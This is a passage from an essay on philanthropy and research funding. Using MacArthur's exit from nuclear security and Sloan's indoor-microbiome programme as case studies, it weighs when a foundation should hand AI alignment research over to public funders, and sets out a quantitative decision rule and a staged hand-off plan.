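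Together with the economics and physics projects described earlier and a second Stanford project, on the data needed to capture people's preferences, these make up nine of the 60 awards. Funders presumably publicised the projects that are easiest to explain, so the other 51 could include one on embedded agency. Still, university researchers lead eight of the nine, and none of the nine projects is about what an agent is.

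### Not yet, or not by this route?

The theory of debate and similar work is probably not yet ready for a separate public programme, and may never need one. University departments already train the researchers, and ordinary grant panels can judge the proofs. A foundation could move the most conventional projects to those panels now and keep paying for the projects they decline, along with workshops where complexity theorists, economists and machine-learning researchers meet. After a few years, it should check whether the new recruits still work on alignment.

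Agent foundations seems unlikely to reach public funding by this route. Since 2013 it has not gained the independent groups and outside users that a slowly maturing field would have. The organisation that did most to start it has largely left, and its researchers have scattered. Another five years probably won't produce a field that a grant agency could take over, although one striking result could change that, as Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar did for electricity.

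Failing the tests is a reason not to attempt a hand-off, but it is only weak evidence that the research isn't worth funding. Supporting 20 people at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI and biosecurity in 2026. Even if the chance of success is low, the money could be well spent if the defenders are even partly right about testing. AI progress may also make people who can choose good definitions and work out what to prove more valuable, by making proofs easier to produce. Resolution's founders point out that AI models have begun to settle open mathematical conjectures, and suggest that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

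A funder in this position should plan to keep funding the work and avoid building an organisation that one board decision could close. Five-year fellowships for individuals, funded by at least two donors and based at universities or non-profits, would be safer than another MIRI team. They would also make the researchers eligible for public calls that suit part of their work. The fellows could publish a short list of open problems at the start, and mathematicians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers from outside the field could review it at the end. The reviewers should ask whether anyone else has used the fellows' definitions to prove a theorem, design an experiment or change how a model is trained. If two rounds of fellowships produce no good example of this, the funder should stop.

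## What is lost by leaving too early, and what by staying too long?

A foundation that leaves before public funders are ready can lose the people it trained and the institutions it built. If it stays for years after public funders are ready, it spends money that could have started another field. Researchers know more about premature exits because grantees who lose their funding complain, and a field that was never started has no grantees to do so.

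### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation set up a programme on international peace and security in 1984 and became one of the largest private funders of work to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Its grantees were mostly think tanks, university centres and advocacy groups, so they shaped policy as much as they did research. But few other exits by a dominant funder are as well documented as MacArthur's.

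In December 2015 the MacArthur Foundation's board endorsed a time-limited strategy, one of its four "Big Bets", to end the production of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and eliminate existing stocks. The evaluators it hired counted 228 grants worth $100.8 million between October 2014 and June 2020. In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) credit grantees with contributing to several decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. But the strategy needed a stable system of nuclear treaties by 2025, and they saw no evidence that the system was becoming stable enough.

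MacArthur told its grantees in February 2021 that it would leave the field. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that staff saw no "line of sight" to the strategy's goals in the time allowed. The foundation then spent about $30 million over three years on a final round of grants.

Some people in the field doubt this explanation. The evaluators had assessed one strategy and warned against applying their findings to the whole field. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* believes that internal politics and new priorities caused the exit. The comment is second-hand, but it fits Petrovich's finding that exits usually follow a change of leadership. MacArthur got a new president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led its nuclear programme, left in 2020.

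### Who replaced the money?

MacArthur had been giving about $15 million of the $47 million a year that private donors spent on nuclear issues, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Estimates of its share vary a lot, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* puts it at nearly 60% in one year.

Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year from 2024, and Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* estimated the gap at over $7 million. Both forecasts relied on a plan by Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, to give about $10 million a year. Todd reports that this money was to come from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023 after FTX collapsed. By his figures, the field's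 yearly total fell from $50 million to $30 million.

In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that had funded the field for years, launched a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the money was to last two years, so the annual amount was about a third of what MacArthur used to give. The first awards came in January 2026, about two years after MacArthur had planned to stop making nuclear grants. Twelve projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications, shared $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

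### What happened to the people left behind?

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews. MacArthur had given $12.8 million in flexible support to ten organisations that the rest of the field relied on. Nearly half of the ten had found at least some replacement money, but most were worried that they could not carry on as before. A few grantees elsewhere in the programme said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

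Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" with very high confidence. The evaluators did not count departures and finished their interviews in July 2024, so it is too early to say whether this happened. Some organisations coped well. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls his organisation "very stable", though he hadn't expected MacArthur to leave. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was grateful for three years' notice but still found the exit disruptive.

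A minority view is that the field needed a shake-up. SoGive, a group that researches charities, spoke to several experts about filling the gap MacArthur left. Most were in favour, which is to be expected of people in the field, but a few outsiders thought that MacArthur had spent a lot for little result and that "creative destruction" would let in new ideas. The 2024 evaluators partly support this view, since they describe a field that the same people had led for decades. But a funder's exit is a poor way to bring in new people if the newest entrants leave first.

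### Why government didn't take over

The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to a count quoted in Persbo and Seyle's *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025). As more large foundations left in the 2000s, many nuclear policy groups turned to governments, but that money shrank too. The Hewlett Foundation's nuclear programme, also time-limited, made its last grants in 2014 (ORS Impact, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, 2015).

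The field had no obvious public funder, because many of its organisations exist to question the policies of the government that would have to pay them. Toma sees private funding as a necessary check on a government that spends more than $63 billion a year on nuclear forces. But the government did take over some practical work that it wanted done, leaving donors to fund the criticism. The commenter on Todd's post recalls that MacArthur had supported research that led to the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

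The field also did badly on two of the four tests. The 2024 evaluators found that it had not built public support for its policies, so few people outside the field would defend a budget. Its results are also hard to show. James McKeon of Carnegie told Axios that every day without nuclear war could count as a success, but that funders wanted to be more specific.

### Sloan leaves the microbes in buildings

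The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation routinely ends programmes and lists 20 completed ones on its website, from a census of marine life to synthetic biology. One, which began in 2004, aimed to create a field that would study the microbes in homes, vehicles and water systems.

DNA sequencing had by then transformed research on microbes in soil, oceans and the human body, but few people had applied it to buildings. Engineers who studied buildings had cheap new sensors but mostly ignored microbes. Sloan spent more than $50 million over 15 years to bring microbiologists and these engineers together, according to Hicks, Coil and colleagues in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community consolidation*.

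One study compared the researchers behind 307 Sloan-funded papers with 698 other authors who had published in the same journals over the same years. Sloan's researchers formed a denser and better connected network, but the terms of the grants probably account for some of those links. The papers also date from 2017 or earlier, when Sloan was still paying, so we can't tell from them whether the community lasted.

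Sloan's last grant to its research centre at the University of Oregon, $1 million in 2017, was partly to help the centre find a lasting source of income (Sloan Foundation, 2017). In January 2020 the *Viruses in the Built Environment (VIBE) meeting report* was still asking for new funders. It accepted that a young field is a risk and expected that researchers would have to demonstrate an effect on human health to keep any funding. Four years earlier, Stephens (2016), in *What Have We Learned about the Microbiomes of Indoor Environments?*, had found the new DNA studies illuminating but still asked, topic by topic, whether they added anything to a century of growing microbes from building samples.

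Public money arrived in 2022, when NSF gave a group of universities $26 million over five years, renewable for another five, to design buildings that discourage harmful microbes and encourage useful ones (Work in Mind, *US researchers to investigate built environment microbial communities to support healthier buildings*, 2022). That is about $5.2 million a year, compared with Sloan's average of about $3.3 million.

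This looks like a successful hand-off with a gap of a few years, but the money went to one centre, and the COVID-19 pandemic probably did a lot to interest public funders in indoor air. No study seems to have counted how many of Sloan's grantees left the subject during the gap. Sloan's researchers were better placed than the nuclear policy groups because NSF already funded microbiology and engineering, so most of them could probably return to ordinary work in their own disciplines.

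### Could public money make a field worse?

MacArthur's grantees feared that no public money would come. Some alignment researchers fear that it will, and would prefer no funding at all to government funding. They argue that politicians can't judge research, so they rely on experts, and that in a large field the typical researcher has more influence than the best one over which work becomes well known, and therefore over who looks like an expert.

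If a government suddenly gave alignment research many times its present budget, people from other areas would relabel their projects to win grants, and most of the field might soon be doing work that does little for alignment. The people doing that work would then review proposals, train newcomers and advise ministers. Good research could continue, but outsiders and students would struggle to find it. Alignment research has no test as decisive as the clinical trials that expose ineffective cancer treatments. Some of the money might also fund work that makes AI systems more capable without making them safer.

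One reply to the worry that public funding attracts opportunists is that the source of the money matters little. Machine learning became a huge field with a lot of public support and still progressed rapidly. French universities and institutes employ many pure mathematicians in permanent public posts, and French mathematics is among the best in the world. Private grantmakers also often judge projects by superficial signs, and a billion dollars of philanthropic money could attract the same opportunists.

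The reply is right that private money has the same problem. But machine-learning researchers can quickly see whether a method works and mathematicians can check a proof, so neither field is evidence that a big budget is safe where progress is hard to see. I think the argument is a strong reason against a large, sudden public programme in a field that fails the settled-methods and results tests, but a much weaker one against modest grants for well-defined projects or for subfields with better feedback. Funders making those smaller grants would still have to watch that researchers don't crowd into whatever is easiest to measure.

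### What staying too long costs

The evidence on late exits is much thinner. There seems to be no evaluation of a foundation that stayed too long, and a field that never started because the money stayed elsewhere has no researchers to interview. What follows is mostly argument, with a few examples.

A field that stays with one funder depends on that funder's judgement. Toma, who has closed down an organisation, thinks some funders keep favourite grantees out of ego, inertia or personal ties. They may become a grantee's only source of money without giving it enough to do well, which she calls "philanthropic life-support". A funder's mistakes also affect the whole field, as they did when Coefficient Giving was slow on technical safety work. Its choices affect other fields too. Todd reports that it didn't fill the gap in nuclear funding because it had raised its standards and chosen to focus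 on AI safety and biosecurity.

Staying also ties up money. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation which never ends programmes can't change with the times or support different grantees. Small sums can matter a great deal at the start of a field. In the 1980s NIH turned down Leroy Hood's proposal for an automatic DNA sequencer, and the warehouse-store entrepreneur Sol Price paid for it at $200,000 a year. Conn and Laney (2025), in *Science Philanthropy Stories*, repeat an estimate that the machine created over $800 billion of economic value. That figure probably includes a lot of value that came from other people's work, and most grants of this size return very little. Still, five years of Price's support would have cost about a fifteenth of what MacArthur spent on nuclear issues in one year.

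Finally, a funder that hasn't prepared a hand-off may miss a political opening. Nuclear negotiations went well between 2010 and 2016, and many countries reduced or gave up their weapons-grade material. MacArthur's board endorsed its strategy in December 2015, less than a year before an election that brought in a president hostile to such agreements. Although MacArthur's problem was starting late rather than leaving late, it shows how quickly an opening can close. Persbo and Seyle say people respond to slow-moving risks in a cycle of panic and neglect.

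The AI incidents of 2026 may have created such an opening. That October, Britain gave AISI extra money without specifying an amount for alignment research. If a foundation had already tested a grant programme with AISI, it could have asked ministers for a specific sum, though we can't know whether they would have agreed. Public money that arrives in a panic may also disappear once people lose interest, so a foundation that leaves as soon as the money arrives could be leaving too early.

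### A rule for deciding

A simple rule can put these costs on one scale. It compares how much useful research each choice would produce in a typical year, in any units as long as they are the same throughout:

- P is what the field yields under philanthropy.
- G is what it yields if public funding takes over and holds.
- L is what it yields if public funding fails.
- B is what the freed money earns elsewhere.

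Let q be the chance that public funding holds. If the foundation stays, it gets P. If it leaves, it can expect:

qG + (1 − q)L + B

The foundation should hand off when this is more than P. If G is larger than L, that means:

q > (P − B − L) / (G − L)

Suppose P is 10, G is 12 and L is 2. If the freed money does well elsewhere, so that B is 5, the threshold is (10 − 5 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.3. The foundation should then leave if the chance that public funding holds is above 0.3, even if it is more likely to fail. If B is only 1, the threshold rises to 0.7.

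| Situation | P | G | L | B | Hand off if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freed money does well elsewhere | 10 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Freed money does little elsewhere | 10 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Same, but the funder can return cheaply | 10 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Public funders choose weaker projects | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Never |

In the third row, L is 6 because the foundation can resume funding before most researchers have left. This figure has to allow for the cost of resuming. If that used up all the freed money, B would be lost whenever public funding failed, and the threshold would be about 0.57 instead of 0.5.

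In the last row the formula gives 1.17, but no probability can exceed 1. Critics of public funding for alignment have this situation in mind. If they are right about G, the rule supports their position no matter how secure the public budget is.

When MacArthur left, no public body was going to take over, so q was close to zero. Under the rule, leaving made sense only if B and L together came to more than P. The foundation evidently thought P was low, while its grantees thought it was much higher because treaties take decades. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that it can be unrealistic to expect dramatic change in five to ten years. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the two sides differed mainly about P.

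In AI safety, B may be fairly low now, because philanthropic money is growing so fast that an extra million dollars may not do much elsewhere. That is a reason to be patient about leaving. However, Coefficient Giving has often been short of grantmakers' time, so B should also include what its staff could do if a public agency took over some of their work.

### How the four tests change the numbers

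**Settled methods** mainly affect G, because a public programme funds better projects when reviewers can tell good work from bad. In the example, raising G from 8 to 12 changes the answer from "never" to a threshold of 0.7.

**Measurable results** raise q, because officials can use them to justify the budget each year. They also protect G, because outsiders can notice if a programme starts to pay for the wrong work. And they help the foundation estimate P more accurately. Without them it would probably set P too high, since it tends to think well of its own grants.

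The **workforce** affects both outcomes. If there are too few senior researchers, public money goes to weak projects and G falls. If many of them have permanent posts that don't depend on grants, they can keep working through a funding gap and L rises. If B is 1, raising L from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.7 to about 0.63. Sloan's researchers probably had a higher L than the staff of nuclear think tanks because more of them had permanent posts.

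A **political constituency** raises q more than anything else does. It doesn't change the threshold, but it can lift a field over it.

None of the tests gives a number for q. A foundation might reasonably put it anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and if the threshold is 0.7, the rule doesn't settle whether to leave. This is usually a reason to find out more first.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares only leaving now with never leaving, but a foundation can also wait and learn. Suppose B is 1, L is 2 and q is 0.8. Leaving now is worth 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 3 = 11 a year, and staying is worth 10. If a two-year trial would show for certain whether public funding will hold, the foundation could leave only if the trial succeeds. It could expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 10 = 12.4 a year after the trial.

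The foundation gets 10 instead of 11 in each of the trial's two years, so it loses 2 in total. It gains 1.4 a year after that, which makes up the loss in about a year and a half. Real trials are less certain than this, and an opening might close while the foundation waits. But even if the delay reduced q, waiting would eventually produce a net gain as long as q stayed above one third.

The rule also treats the field as a single block. Suppose it has two halves, each with a P of 5, an L of 1 and a B of 0.5. Public funders would do well with the first half, giving it a G of 8, and badly with the second, giving it a G of 4. The totals are the same as before, so the threshold for the whole field is 0.7. For the first half alone, it is (5 − 0.5 − 1) / (8 − 1) = 0.5, and the second half should never leave. If q is 0.6, the foundation should hand off the first half and keep the second. This assumes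 that each half can continue without the other, which may not hold if one depends on the other for ideas.

Other donors are missing too. A private donor was supposed to replace MacArthur, but it failed for reasons unrelated to nuclear policy.

### Leaving in stages

A staged hand-off lets a foundation estimate the terms before it risks much. In the first stage, the foundation learns about G while its own grants continue, so a failure does little harm. In the next stage, it learns about q from how the public body behaves. In the last stage, it keeps a reserve so that L stays high.

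| Stage | What the foundation does | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint call | Keeps its own grants and pays part of a small public call | Two rounds each bring at least two fundable proposals per award | Most reviewers reject the field's central work as unsound |
| 2. Move projects | Stops renewing grants for work that the call covers, and keeps paying for training, meetings and independent checks | The public body pays from its own budget two years running, and the money reaches researchers on time | The public body cancels a call or pays more than six months late |
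| 3. Taper | Cuts its other support in steps over about four years, with tie-off grants | The budget survives a proposed cut or a change of government, and newcomers without donor money replace those who leave | The budget falls by more than a quarter, or outside reviewers find that projects have drifted away from the problem |
| 4. Reserve | Keeps two years of emergency money and one grantmaker who knows the field | Five years pass without a need for it | Senior researchers start to leave faster than the field replaces them |

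NSF and Open Philanthropy did something like stage 1 when they jointly funded a programme on safe learning systems in 2023. Going back always means returning to the previous stage, so if a call in stage 2 were cancelled, the foundation would renew its project grants. The numbers in the table are judgements. A foundation should agree its own numbers with the public body before the first call, publish them, and ask someone independent of both funders to say when the field has met them. MacArthur's staff drew a similar lesson from their own exit and advised funders to plan concretely for the end from the start.

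The reserve has to exist before anyone needs it, because public funding often fails in many fields at once, and researchers in all of them then ask the same foundations for help. After the American cuts that began in January 2025, foundations started programmes to keep early-career scientists and continue threatened projects. But they warned that they could "fill gaps, not gulfs", in the words of Harvey Fineberg, a retired foundation president quoted in Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). For a field that used to cost a foundation $20 million a year, a reserve of $20 million would keep half of the work going for two years.

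Money held in reserve can't do much else in the meantime. If a reserve cut B from 1 to 0.5 and raised L from 2 to 6, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to about 0.58, so the reserve would be worth having. If it cut B by the same amount but raised L only to 2.5, the threshold would stay at about 0.7 and the foundation might as well spend the money.

If a political opening arrives while the field is still in stage 1, the foundation should help the public body ask for money straight away, since the chance may not come again for years. The foundation should still withdraw its own grants at the planned pace. The field would then have more money than usual for a year or two, so new awards should start slowly enough for the field to find good people.
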